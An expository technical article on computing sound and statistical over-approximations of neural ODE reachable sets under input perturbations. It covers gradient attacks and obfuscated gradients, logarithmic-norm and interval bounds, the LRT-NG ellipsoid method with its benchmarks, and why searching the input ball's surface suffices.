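# Bounding the reachable sets of neural ODEs when the input is perturbed

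## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and what counts as a bound

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a machine-learning model that turns an input into an output by following a differential equation for a fixed time. A conventional neural network passes its input through a finite stack of layers. A neural ODE has a hidden state x(t), a vector of n numbers that changes continuously, and a neural network f that sets the speed and direction of the change:

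dx/dt = f(x), with x(0) the input and x(T) the output.

Training adjusts the weights of f until x(T) is useful for the task. Tian Qi Chen and colleagues popularised the name "neural ODE" in 2018, but the idea is close to the residual network, an older and now standard architecture in which every layer adds a correction to its own input. Replacing the continuous motion with jumps of length h, so that each new state is x + h·f(x), gives a residual network.

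The flow, χ(t, x), maps a starting state x to the state reached at time t. De Marinis, Murari and colleagues point out in *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) that the network a neural ODE defines is its flow at time T. A flow cannot change the number of coordinates, so an image classifier needs ordinary layers before the ODE to extract features and more after it to produce one score per class. A network of this mixed kind is called a general neural ODE.

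Inputs are rarely exact, since sensors are noisy and an adversary may alter an image on purpose. The usual model is an input ball, the set of all inputs within distance δ₀ of a given input x₀. Some methods instead use a box, with a separate range for each coordinate. The reachable set at time t is the set of states the flow reaches from the ball at that time, {χ(t, x) : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ₀}. For a nonlinear f, this set generally has no formula, so the practical aim is an over-approximation, a simple shape such as a ball or box that contains the whole reachable set and as little else as possible. A sequence of such enclosures at successive times is called a reachtube.

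*TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) names two settings where the enclosure matters: neural ODEs that control physical machines, and classifiers inside automated decision pipelines. For a classifier, suppose the unperturbed image ends at a point 0.2 from the nearest class boundary. If a ball of radius less than 0.2 around that point contains the reachable set, no perturbation within δ₀ can change the label. If the best available enclosure has radius 0.3, the label may still be safe, but this enclosure doesn't prove it. A loose bound can therefore make a good model look unsafe, which is why so much of the work on these methods goes into tightening the bounds.

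### Why attacks do not settle the question

An alternative that takes less computation is to test individual perturbations, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts at a random point in the input ball, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and moves the point back whenever it leaves the ball. Finding a misclassified input proves that the classifier is not robust there, but failing to find one does not prove that it is robust. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness over every input in the ball, and an attack tests only finitely many.

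Neural ODEs are an unusually clear example of how this goes wrong. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) compared them with convolutional networks of about the same size. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a one-step gradient attack with pixel changes of up to 5/255 left the neural ODE with 43.0% accuracy and the convolutional network with 13.7%. They explained the gap with the theorem that two solutions of the same differential equation never meet, so in one dimension a perturbed trajectory stays between its neighbours.

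The theorem is true, but its bound is weaker than it seems. The neighbouring trajectories can diverge, as they do under dx/dt = x, where every gap grows by a factor of e per unit of time. In two or more dimensions, neighbours do not confine a trajectory at all, because it can pass around them without touching them.

A year later, in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) built neural ODE blocks with a stability proof. They tested the blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with pixel changes of up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results against PGD looked excellent. They then ran two attacks that depend less on the gradient of the usual loss. CW works on the margin between class scores, and SPSA queries the model's outputs without using gradients.

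| Model (64 channels) | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network with a stabilised ODE block as first layer | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Network made of stabilised ODE blocks throughout | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Ordinary residual network trained against attacks | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

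The cause appears to be the numerical solver. An adaptive solver chooses its step sizes from an error estimate, so the steps change with the input and corrupt the gradient that PGD relies on. When Huang and colleagues switched to fixed-step solvers, PGD alone reduced accuracy to 0% for both their stabilised block and a plain neural ODE. The stability proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees that some safe input radius exists for any tolerated change in the output, but doesn't establish whether that radius is close to 0.031.

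This does not quite refute the earlier comparison. Yan and colleagues used a fixed-step solver, so their neural ODEs' advantage over convolutional networks needs another explanation and may be real. But being more robust than a convolutional network is a weak property. Even after training on noisy images, their SVHN model kept only 27.2% accuracy under PGD at 5/255.

### How a perturbation grows

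To bound the reachable set one needs to know how the flow stretches the ball. The local answer is the deformation gradient F(t, x) = ∂χ(t, x)/∂x, an n × n matrix. Its i-th column is the rate at which the state at time t moves when coordinate i of the starting state changes. Nobody has a formula for χ, yet F obeys a differential equation of its own, and Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, derive it in three moves. Swap the order of the two derivatives, so that ∂F/∂t = ∂/∂x (∂χ/∂t). Since χ solves the neural ODE, replace ∂χ/∂t by f(χ(t, x)). Then apply the chain rule:

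dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, with F(0) = I.

This is the variational equation. The Jacobian ∂f/∂x, the matrix of derivatives of f, is evaluated at the current state χ(t, x). F starts as the identity matrix I because the flow at time 0 maps every point to itself. A solver can integrate x and F together in one forward pass.

The stretching factor ‖F‖ is the most by which F lengthens any small perturbation. To get from small perturbations to the whole ball, walk in a straight line from x₀ to some other input x and add up the effect of F along the way. The two outputs then differ by at most the largest stretching factor met on that line times ‖x − x₀‖. So

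radius of the reachable set ≤ (largest ‖F(t, x)‖ over the ball) × δ₀.

Computing F at the centre is easy. The difficulty is in the word "largest": F differs from one starting point to the next, and a sound bound has to cover all of them, including those that no solver has ever run. (It suffices to look for the farthest state among trajectories that start on the surface of the ball, which helps but still leaves infinitely many.)

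### Two bounds that need no trajectories

One can avoid F by bounding how fast two solutions separate. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f, an upper limit on how much f changes per unit of distance. Two solutions at distance d have velocities that differ by at most L·d. Even if all of that difference pushes them apart, their distance grows by at most a factor of exp(Lt) in time t.

The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, since two solutions may also circle each other or approach. Only the part of the velocity difference that points along the line between them changes their distance. Suppose f satisfies the one-sided condition

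(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ m ‖x − y‖².

The left side is half the rate of change of the squared distance between the two solutions, so the distance grows by at most a factor of exp(mt). *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to neural ODEs and shows how to find m, which is the largest logarithmic norm of the Jacobian over the relevant states. For Euclidean distance, the logarithmic norm of a matrix A is the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2. The general definition is the limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to 0 from above. Since ‖I + hA‖ ≤ 1 + h‖A‖, the logarithmic norm never exceeds the ordinary norm, so exp(mt) is never larger than exp(Lt) when both constants come from the same Jacobians.

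Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii independently introduced the logarithmic norm in 1958 to improve error bounds for differential equations, according to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2025). Unlike an ordinary norm, it can be negative, in which case the bound shrinks with time.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Take dx/dt = Ax with

A = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]], δ₀ = 0.1.

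Here F is the same for every starting point, F(t) = e^(−t) · [[1, 4t], [0, 1]], so its stretching factor gives the exact radius, which is 1.56 at t = 1. The symmetric part of A is [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], with eigenvalues 1 and −3, so m = 1. The norm of A is 2 + √5, so L ≈ 4.24.

| | Radius at t = 1 | Radius at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 0.156 | 0.0135 |
| Logarithmic-norm bound, 0.1 · exp(mt) | 0.272 | 14.8 |
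| Lipschitz bound, 0.1 · exp(Lt) | 6.9 | 158 million |

For the classifier with 0.2 to spare, the perturbation cannot change the label at t = 1, but neither bound is tight enough to prove it. The bounds do worse in the later column. Both eigenvalues of A are −1, so every solution eventually decays to 0; the ball grows to a radius of about 0.157 near t = 0.87 and then shrinks. The logarithmic-norm bound misses this shrinking because it assumes the perturbation always points in the direction of fastest growth, while real perturbations turn away from that direction. Following F accounts for this turning, as does measuring distance with an ellipsoid suited to the dynamics.

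A nonlinear network adds a difficulty, because m has to hold wherever the solutions may go. With a single layer, f(x) = σ(Wx + b), where the activation function σ has slopes between some c > 0 and 1, the Jacobian is always DW for a diagonal matrix D with entries between c and 1, and m is the largest logarithmic norm of DW over all such D. Training the network to make m negative would make perturbations die out, but De Marinis and colleagues warn that this may reduce accuracy considerably. They aim instead for a moderate positive value, which ordinary training generally does not produce by itself.

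### Interval arithmetic and the wrapping effect

Another method is to run the computation on the whole input set at once. Interval arithmetic does this by replacing each number with a range that is sure to contain it. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, so [1, 2] − [3, 5] = [1 − 5, 2 − 3] = [−4, −1]. Weights and increasing activation functions are applied to both ends of a range. With outward rounding, the result contains every value that exact inputs could produce, so it is a proven bound.

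The weakness of interval arithmetic is that it ignores how quantities depend on one another. If x lies in [0, 1], it puts x − x in [−1, 1], even though x − x is always 0. In a differential equation, this kind of error occurs at every time step and compounds, which is called the wrapping effect.

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) works through Ramon Moore's classical illustration, a square that rotates without changing size under dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x. An interval box must have its sides parallel to the axes, so when the square has turned by an angle θ, the smallest box that contains it is wider by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is √2 at 45 degrees. The next step starts from that larger box. After eight steps of 45 degrees, the square is back where it began with its original width of 0.1, but the box is sixteen times as wide, at 0.1 · (√2)⁸ = 1.6.

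Shorter steps, the usual remedy for numerical error, make this worse. Re-boxing every 22.5 degrees enlarges the box 72-fold in one turn, and as the steps shrink the factor approaches exp(2π), about 535. The Lipschitz bound gives the same limit for this system, where L = 1. The logarithmic norm of a rotation is 0, so the bound based on it keeps a ball at its true size forever, though no single bound that is easy to compute is tightest for every system.

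The same problem can also occur in systems that rotate less neatly. Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, iterates a simple digital filter whose output settles near 14. The interval version reaches a width of 117 after 10 steps and about 10³³ after 100. The filter multiplies its last two values by 1.8 and −0.9, and the negative coefficient keeps it stable. But interval widths always add, so they grow as though both coefficients were positive.

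The standard remedy, due to Rudolf Lohner, is to rotate the coordinate axes with the set. Zhang and Yap tested this on the rotating square by covering the reachable set with small boxes at nine times over a full turn. The cover needed 85 boxes each time when the internal calculation used Lohner's method, but the number rose with plain re-boxing.

Some excess comes from enclosing the reachable set in a convex shape, not from the time steps. Under dx/dt = 0, dy/dt = x², the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) bends into a piece of a parabola by t = 1. Any convex shape that contains the parabola's two ends, such as a ball, box or ellipsoid, also contains the point (0, 1) midway between them, which no solution comes near. This is true however exact the calculation is. Many small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but the number needed can be large. In two dimensions, Zhang and Yap needed 213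 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02. In the worst case, the count grows exponentially with the dimension.

### What a guarantee covers

Enclosures of the same size can give different guarantees, partly because they can cover different times. An end enclosure contains the reachable set at one moment, while a full enclosure contains every state visited between two moments. An end enclosure at T is enough for a classifier, which uses only x(T). For a vehicle, enclosures at t = 0.3 and t = 0.4 may both be clear of an obstacle that the vehicle hits at t = 0.35, so a reachtube made only of end enclosures does not rule out collisions between those times.

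To find a full enclosure for a set E of current states and a step h, a solver guesses a somewhat larger box G and checks it. If E + [0, h]·f(G) lies inside G, no solution from E can leave G during the step, because none moves fast enough within G to get out. For Moore's square, with E = [0.95, 1.05] × [−0.05, 0.05] and h = 0.1, one possible guess is G = [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.2, 0.1]. The velocities in G lie in [−0.2, 0.1] × [−1.1, −0.9], so E + [0, h]·f(G) lies in [0.93, 1.06] × [−0.16, 0.05], which is inside G. Interval solvers generally need such a box even when the user wants only the end state, since they evaluate the error term of each step over it.

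Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. A sound, or deterministic, guarantee is a proof that no reachable state lies outside the computed set. The proof may concern either the exact solution or the output of a particular solver, which can differ because solvers introduce numerical errors. A statistical guarantee is based on randomly drawn starting points and holds with probability at least 1 − γ, where the user chooses the failure probability γ.

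That probability applies to runs of the method, not to inputs. With γ = 0.01, at least 99% of runs, each with fresh random samples, return a set that contains every reachable state. In the remaining runs, the set misses some reachable states. There is no limit on how far outside the set a trajectory may then end, and nothing in the output shows that the run failed.

Sayed and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable for monitoring a running system but unacceptable where safety is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a failure probability of one in a billion would be smaller than many risks that engineers accept in hardware. In practice, the problem is that γ accounts only for randomness in the sampling. If the method also relies on an estimated quantity, such as a Lipschitz constant inferred from samples, the stated confidence is no more reliable than that estimate.

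## LRT-NG: carrying an ellipsoid forward with interval arithmetic

Lagrangian reachability (LRT) soundly bounds the reachable set by following the trajectory from the centre of the input ball and, at each time step, drawing a ball around it large enough to contain every other trajectory. Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Lagrangian Reachability*, designed it for nonlinear differential equations in general. They took the idea from continuum mechanics, where the deformation gradient describes how an elastic body changes shape, and treated the input ball as the body. Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, presented LRT-NG ("the next generation"), which can enclose the states of small neural ODEs on which LRT fails.

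### A proven limit on the stretching factor

Both tools start from the rule, given in the previous section, that the radius of the reachable set is at most the largest stretching factor times δ₀. Written out in full, the difference between the outputs for x₀ and for another input x is an integral along the straight line between them:

χ(t, x) − χ(t, x₀) = [ ∫₀¹ F(t, x₀ + s(x − x₀)) ds ] (x − x₀).

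The bracket is an average of deformation gradients. An average cannot have a larger norm than the largest matrix in it, and x − x₀ has length at most δ₀, which gives the rule. (The 2017 proof replaces the average with the value of F at a single point on the line. In two or more dimensions no such point need exist: rotations by every angle average to the zero matrix, and no rotation is zero. The inequality holds all the same.)

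To bound ‖F‖ for all starting points at once, LRT works with an interval matrix [F], whose entries are ranges wide enough to contain F(t, x) for every x in the ball. This matrix follows an interval version of the variational equation,

d[F]/dt = (∂f/∂x)([X]) [F], with [F](0) = I.

Here [X] is a box that contains all current reachable states, and (∂f/∂x)([X]) holds the range of each entry of the Jacobian over that box. It remains to find a number Λ that is at least as large as the norm of every matrix in [F]. LRT-NG runs several published algorithms for this and keeps the smallest answer. The radius at time i is then

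δᵢ = Λᵢ δ₀.

Every replacement on the way can only enlarge the result, so the bound is sound.

The 2017 algorithm restarts [F] from I at every step and multiplies the stretch factors, which can overestimate the total stretch by a lot. If one step doubles lengths horizontally and halves them vertically, and the next does the reverse, the two factors multiply to 4 even though the ball has returned to its original shape. LRT-NG instead carries a single [F] forward from time 0.

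### An ellipsoid of minimal volume

A round ball is often a poor fit for the reachable set. In the two-dimensional linear system from the previous section, the deformation gradient at t = 1 is F = e⁻¹ · [[1, 4], [0, 1]], which turns the input ball of radius 0.1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 0.156 and 0.0087. The smallest ball containing this ellipse has 18 times its area.

LRT avoids some of this waste by measuring distance differently. It picks an invertible matrix A and uses the metric that assigns a displacement v the length ‖Av‖. The states within a given distance of the centre then form an ellipsoid. If A₀ is the matrix for time 0 (the identity, for a round input ball), the stretching factor becomes the largest value of ‖A F A₀⁻¹‖. Any invertible A gives a valid enclosure, so the choice of A affects only the enclosure's size.

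The choice of metric greatly affects the enclosure's size. Cyranka and colleagues also ran LRT with Euclidean distance throughout. The enclosure blew up on three of their eight test systems and ended larger than it began on the other five. On the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional test system, the Euclidean version finished with 1.45 times the initial volume, while LRT with adapted metrics finished with 4.3 billionths of the initial volume.

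In more than two dimensions, LRT found A by solving an optimisation problem numerically at every step, which was slow. Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Tight Continuous-Time Reachtubes for Lagrangian Reachability*, replaced this with a formula that builds A from the eigenvectors of F. They proved that this A minimises ‖A F A⁻¹‖, the stretching factor when the same A measures distance before and after the step. The LRT-NG paper calls this "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem", because a small stretching factor doesn't imply a small ellipsoid. For example, if F doubles lengths along one axis and halves them along the other, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes and A is the identity, so the enclosure is a disc of radius 2δ₀, with four times the area of the true image.

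LRT-NG minimises the volume itself. Its metric is

Â = A₀F⁻¹,

where F is the deformation gradient at the centre of the ball. The proof that no other choice does better is short. An ellipsoid of radius Λδ₀ in the metric A has a volume proportional to Λⁿ / |det A|. Write B = A F A₀⁻¹, so that Λ = ‖B‖. The absolute determinant of B is the product of its n singular values, none of which exceeds ‖B‖, and therefore

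Λⁿ ≥ |det B| = |det A| · |det F| / |det A₀|.

Dividing by |det A| gives

Λⁿ / |det A| ≥ |det F| / |det A₀|.

The right side does not depend on A, so it is a lower bound on the volume for every metric. When A = Â, B is the identity and Λ = 1, so the two sides are equal.

F⁻¹ maps a displacement back to time 0, where A₀ measures it. All the deformation goes into the ellipsoid's shape, while its radius in the new metric stays at δ₀. In the linear example, the result is exactly the thin ellipse. Updating the metric takes little computation because LRT-NG multiplies the previous Â by the inverse of the deformation gradient for the latest step, with no optimisation.

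The theorem only proves the metric optimal for a single matrix, F at the centre. In a nonlinear system, F varies over the ball and [F] is wider still, so Λ rises above 1 and another metric might give a smaller volume. LRT-NG's ellipsoid is the best one for the linearised flow, and it should be close to the best overall as long as the input ball is small.

### Cutting the ellipsoid with a ball

A thin ellipsoid is also sensitive to errors in [F]. Suppose [F] in the linear example contains matrices that differ from F by up to 0.01 in norm. With Euclidean distance, this raises the stretching factor only from 1.558 to at most 1.568. The metric Â, however, multiplies the error by F⁻¹, whose norm is 11.5, so Λ may rise from 1 to 1.115. The long half-axis of the ellipse then grows to 0.174 and extends beyond the Euclidean ball of radius 0.157.

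The ball and the ellipsoid both contain every reachable state, so their intersection does too. LRT-NG computes both and puts its box [X] around the intersection. According to Gruenbacher and colleagues, earlier work had treated the two shapes as competing options. The extra computation is a second norm bound for the same [F]. A smaller [X] also tightens the bounds at later times, because it gives a narrower range for the Jacobian and hence a narrower [F] at the next step.

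### Keeping the centre a point

The centre's own trajectory is a further source of error. A verified solver cannot return its exact position, only a small box that contains it. LRT passed that box to the solver as the starting point for the next step, so even this single trajectory suffered from the wrapping effect. LRT-NG restarts from the midpoint of the box and accounts for the discrepancy separately. If σᵢ bounds the distance between the true centre and the midpoint at step i, then

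σᵢ = Λᵢ₋₁,ᵢ σᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, with σ₀ = 0.

The first term is the old error after one more step of stretching, where Λᵢ₋₁,ᵢ is the largest stretching factor for that step among states within σᵢ₋₁ of the midpoint. The second term, εᵢ, is the radius of the new box in the current metric. By the triangle inequality, the ellipsoid around the midpoint needs a radius of

δᵢ = Λ₀,ᵢ δ₀ + σᵢ,

where Λ₀,ᵢ is the stretching factor since time 0.

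Errors can still compound under this rule. If each of 1,000 steps adds the same error ε, the total is 1,000ε with a step factor of 1, but 2.1 million ε with a factor of 1.01. The scheme works because of the metric. Â deforms along with the flow, so the step factor is nearly 1 close to the centre and the errors do little more than add up. The paper's claim that this avoids the wrapping effect is slightly too strong, because LRT-NG still re-encloses the error at every step, although it uses a shape that deforms with the flow.

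Put together, one time step runs as follows.

1. Integrate the centre, move to the midpoint of the resulting box and update σ.
2. Integrate [F], using the range of the Jacobian over [X].
3. Compute Â from the deformation gradient at the centre.
4. Bound the norm of [F] in Â and in Euclidean distance, which gives an ellipsoid and a ball.
5. Enclose their intersection in a box, which becomes [X] for the next step.

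LRT used CAPD, a library for computer-assisted proofs about differential equations, for integration. In *Under the Hood of a Stand-Alone LRT Tool*, Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2019) aimed to remove that dependence so that the method could scale to systems the size of deep neural networks. LRT-NG has its own verified Runge–Kutta solver of order 1, 2 or 4, and uses an improved form of Lohner's rotating axes to keep [F] narrow.

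The correctness theorem for LRT-NG covers only the states at the chosen times tᵢ, so its bounds are end enclosures. The 2018 version of LRT also covered the times in between, by enlarging each ball until a solver for logical constraints confirmed that no trajectory left it before the next step.

### Benchmarks

The 2017 tests compared LRT with CAPD and Flow\*, which describes sets by Taylor models (polynomials plus an interval for the error). LRT ended with the smallest volume of the three on seven of eight systems, but CAPD did better on the chaotic Lorenz system. LRT was a slow prototype, and CAPD on its own ran about ten times faster.

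Gruenbacher and colleagues then compared LRT-NG with all three tools on seven classical systems and two neural ODEs. The table gives the average volume of each tool's enclosures up to the time horizon, using its best result among the solver orders tested. "Fail" means the volume blew up before the horizon.

| System (dimensions) | Initial radius | Horizon | LRT-NG | Flow\* | CAPD | LRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
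| Brusselator, a chemical reaction (2) | 0.01 | 9 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 0.01 | 40 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Heart-cell membrane (2) | 0.0001 | 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dubins car, a simple steering model (3) | 0.01 | 15 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.118 | 385 |
| Robot arm (4) | 0.005 | 40 | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Fail |
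| Cartpole, linear controller (4) | 0.0001 | 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | Fail |
| Quadcopter (17) | 0.005 | 2 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ | Fail |
| Cartpole, neural ODE controller (12) | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Cartpole, LTC controller (12) | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | Fail | Fail | Fail |

LRT-NG clearly improves on LRT in every row. Its results against Flow\* and CAPD are more mixed. Flow\* had the smallest volume on three systems, though the ranking depends on the time horizon. In the plotted Brusselator runs, the Flow\* tube blew up before t = 10, while CAPD lasted until t = 19.1 and LRT-NG until t = 22.6.

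The ranking also depends on the size of the input ball. On the heart-cell model with an initial radius of 0.001, ten times the value in the table, LRT-NG's bounds were the first of the three to blow up, while Flow\*'s stayed tight to the end.

In the results table, LRT-NG's enclosure for the quadcopter has a volume 10²⁴ times smaller than CAPD's, but in 17 dimensions an enclosure only has to be 27 times narrower in each direction to achieve that. The table also gives every coordinate an initial radius of 0.005, while the paper's appendix lists exact starting values for eight of the seventeen. If the appendix is right, the true reachable set has zero volume, and the reported volumes measure only the excess that each tool adds.

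Both neural ODEs are controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. Four coordinates describe the cart and pole, and eight more are the states of the neurons. In the first controller, each neuron decays towards the tanh of a weighted sum of all twelve coordinates. The second is a liquid time-constant network (LTC), in which the inputs also change how quickly each neuron responds.

On the first controller, neither Flow\* nor CAPD got past t = 0.135, while LRT-NG reached t = 1 in 100,000 steps. The average volume of LRT-NG's bounds on this controller equals that of a 12-dimensional ball with a radius of about 0.006, roughly 60 times the initial radius. The volume alone does not show how much of this increase is real growth and how much is overestimation.

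The margin on the LTC controller is thinner. Flow\* blew up just before t = 0.29 and CAPD just before 0.33, so the horizon of 0.35 in the table lies barely beyond CAPD's reach. (The text of the paper puts LRT-NG's own limit at 0.57, but the table and the plot stop at 0.35.)

Gruenbacher and colleagues give no figures for speed, but they report that LRT-NG was moderately faster than Flow\* on every benchmark and that CAPD, with its highly optimised interval arithmetic, was much faster than both.

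### Why the enclosure eventually blows up

LRT-NG cannot go much beyond one second, a short time to balance a pole, because its overestimates compound. The interval matrix [F] depends on the range of the Jacobian over [X], and the size of [X] depends on the norm of [F], so any excess in one widens the other at the next step.

A one-dimensional example isolates the effect. Take dx/dt = −x + x² with the input ball centred on 0. The centre never moves, and every solution that starts below 1 decays to 0. The derivative of the right side is −1 + 2x. If all that is known about the current states is that they lie within Λδ₀ of the centre, this derivative may be as large as −1 + 2Λδ₀, so the limit on the stretching factor obeys

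dΛ/dt = (−1 + 2δ₀Λ) Λ, with Λ(0) = 1.

The second term grows with the square of Λ. If δ₀ is below 0.5, the decay outweighs this term and the bound shrinks. Above 0.5, the bound grows to infinity in finite time. The results at t = 1.79 are as follows.

| δ₀ | True distance of the farthest state | Bound, Λδ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | Infinite |

Shorter time steps would not help, because the example has no time steps. It also has no rounding errors or wrapping, both of which loosen the bound further in higher dimensions.

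A smaller input ball does help, but less than one might hope. Suppose that perturbations near the centre grow at rate a, and that the Jacobian changes by at most K per unit of distance. The same calculation then puts the blow-up at

t = (1/a) · ln(1 + a/(Kδ₀)).

With a = K = 1, this time is 4.6 for a radius of 0.01 and 9.2 for a radius of 0.0001, so a radius one hundred times smaller only doubles the time. Another remedy is to split the input set and bound each piece separately, but halving every side of a 12-dimensional box already makes 4,096 pieces.

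Neural networks with tanh activations behave a little better than this example. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so once [X] is wide enough to allow every slope, the range of the Jacobian stops widening. The bound then grows exponentially at a worst-case rate, much like the Lipschitz bound that reached 158 million in the previous section. When a network controls a physical system, the range may keep widening, because the slopes of the physical equations may be unbounded. The cartpole equations, for instance, contain the square of the pole's angular velocity.

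Sophie Neubauer, who published LRT-NG under the name Gruenbacher, also explains in her dissertation, *Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (2023), that the tightness of each enclosure depends on the previous one, so errors accumulate over time. When she extended the two neural cartpole tests to ten seconds, LRT-NG produced infinite or undefined values.

The LRT-NG paper concludes that deterministic methods have trouble with high-dimensional systems over long horizons, and proposes trying a statistical approach next. Work on sound bounds continued elsewhere, and *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) extended it to general neural ODEs. But sampling has a clear appeal for this group, because a numerical solver can run any single trajectory from time 0 to time t without a box around its neighbours. In their next method,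 Gruenbacher and colleagues kept the metric Â but found the radius at each time by solving a separate optimisation problem, so an overestimate at one time cannot enlarge the enclosure at the next. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which builds tubes of such enclosures around the behaviour of an expert controller, still attributes their stability over long horizons to this independence between time steps.

Sampling methods still need a bound on how fast the flow can stretch, to cover the gaps between the sampled points. Neubauer writes that a Lipschitz bound that is too large makes the set of states explode in LRT-NG, but makes the running time explode in the sampling methods.

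## Why it is enough to examine the surface of the input set

To find the radius at time t, the sampling methods that followed LRT-NG, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability and GoTube, look for the input whose trajectory ends farthest from the centre's:

r(t) = max ‖χ(t, x) − χ(t, x₀)‖ over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ₀.

The ball of radius r(t) around χ(t, x₀) is the smallest ball with that centre that contains every reachable state. Measuring distance in LRT-NG's metric Â gives an ellipsoid instead.

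The search can skip the interior of the input ball because the maximum always lies on its surface. For a linear flow, this follows because doubling a perturbation doubles its effect. In the two-dimensional linear system from the previous sections, the farthest input at t = 1 lies on the surface in the direction (0.23, 0.97) from the centre, and it ends 0.156 away. A nonlinear flow can bend a straight line of inputs into a hook, so that the distance first rises and then falls along the line. The theorem still holds in that case, because it guarantees only that some input on the surface ends at least as far away as every input inside.

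### The proof

The proof requires the flow to be a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. Gruenbacher and colleagues derive this by assuming that f has a Lipschitz constant and that every solution exists up to time t. Networks with finite weights and tanh or ReLU activations satisfy both assumptions. The inverse maps an end state to the input it came from by running the differential equation backwards.

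If an input x lies strictly inside the ball and y is its end state, then running the ODE backwards from y leads to x. Since the backward flow is continuous, every state close enough to y leads back to an input that is close to x and still inside the ball. Those states are therefore reachable, so y is an interior point of the reachable set.

Let y be a reachable state farthest from c = χ(t, x₀). Such a state exists because the ball is closed and bounded and the flow is continuous. If y were an interior point of the reachable set, the states just beyond it on the line from c through y would also be reachable, and they are farther from c. So y lies on the boundary of the reachable set, and the input that leads to it must be on the surface of the ball.

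For a smooth f, calculus gives the same result and something more. The gradient of half the squared distance with respect to the input is

Fᵀ ÂᵀÂ (χ(t, x) − χ(t, x₀)),

where F is the deformation gradient at x. The determinant of F equals the exponential of ∫ trace(∂f/∂x) dt along the trajectory, so it is never zero and F is always invertible. The gradient therefore vanishes only at x = x₀. At every other point inside the ball some small move increases the distance, so there are no local maxima in the interior for a gradient search to get stuck in. There may be many on the surface.

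### Flows that break the conditions

Gruenbacher and colleagues write the neural ODE as dx/dt = f(x, x(0), t, θ), where θ stands for the weights. The proof still holds if f depends on t, but not if it depends on the starting point x(0). For example, if dx/dt = −x(0), each input moves at a constant velocity, x(t) = (1 − t)·x(0), and all inputs reach 0 at t = 1, so the map from x(0) to x(1) has no inverse.

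In that example, searching the surface still gives the right radius, 0, but with a slightly different equation it gives the wrong one. For dx/dt = −x(0)³ with inputs between −1 and 1, the surface consists of the points −1 and 1, and the state at t = 1 is x(0) − x(0)³. Both surface points and the centre end at 0, so searching the surface gives a radius of 0. The true radius is larger, because the input 0.577 ends at 0.385.

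The notation is probably broader than Gruenbacher and colleagues intended. Their equation for F has no term for the derivative of f with respect to x(0), so it would also be wrong for models in which f depends directly on x(0).

Delays cause a similar problem. Suppose dx/dt = −x(t − 1) and the state was constant before time 0. Then dx/dt = −x(0) until t = 1, when the solutions from all inputs meet at 0. If the delay is at most 1/e (about 0.37) instead of 1, no solution that starts away from 0 ever reaches it. *Safe Over- and Under-Approximation of Reachable Sets* applies boundary methods to delay equations, but only after limiting the delay with a sensitivity analysis.

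The theorem can fail for the output of a numerical solver even when it holds for the exact flow. One Euler step of length 1 for dx/dt = −x³ turns x into x − x³, the same map for which the surface search failed above. Sufficiently short steps prevent this. An Euler step of length h reduces the distance d between two states by at most hLd, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f, so distinct states stay distinct whenever hL is below 1; in the example it is 3.

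Augmented neural ODEs are a more practical exception. Dupont, Doucet and Teh introduced them in 2019 to get around the restriction that trajectories cannot cross. These models append zeros to the input, which gives trajectories extra dimensions to pass one another. The padded input ball has no interior in the larger space, so the proof does not narrow down which of its points ends farthest away.

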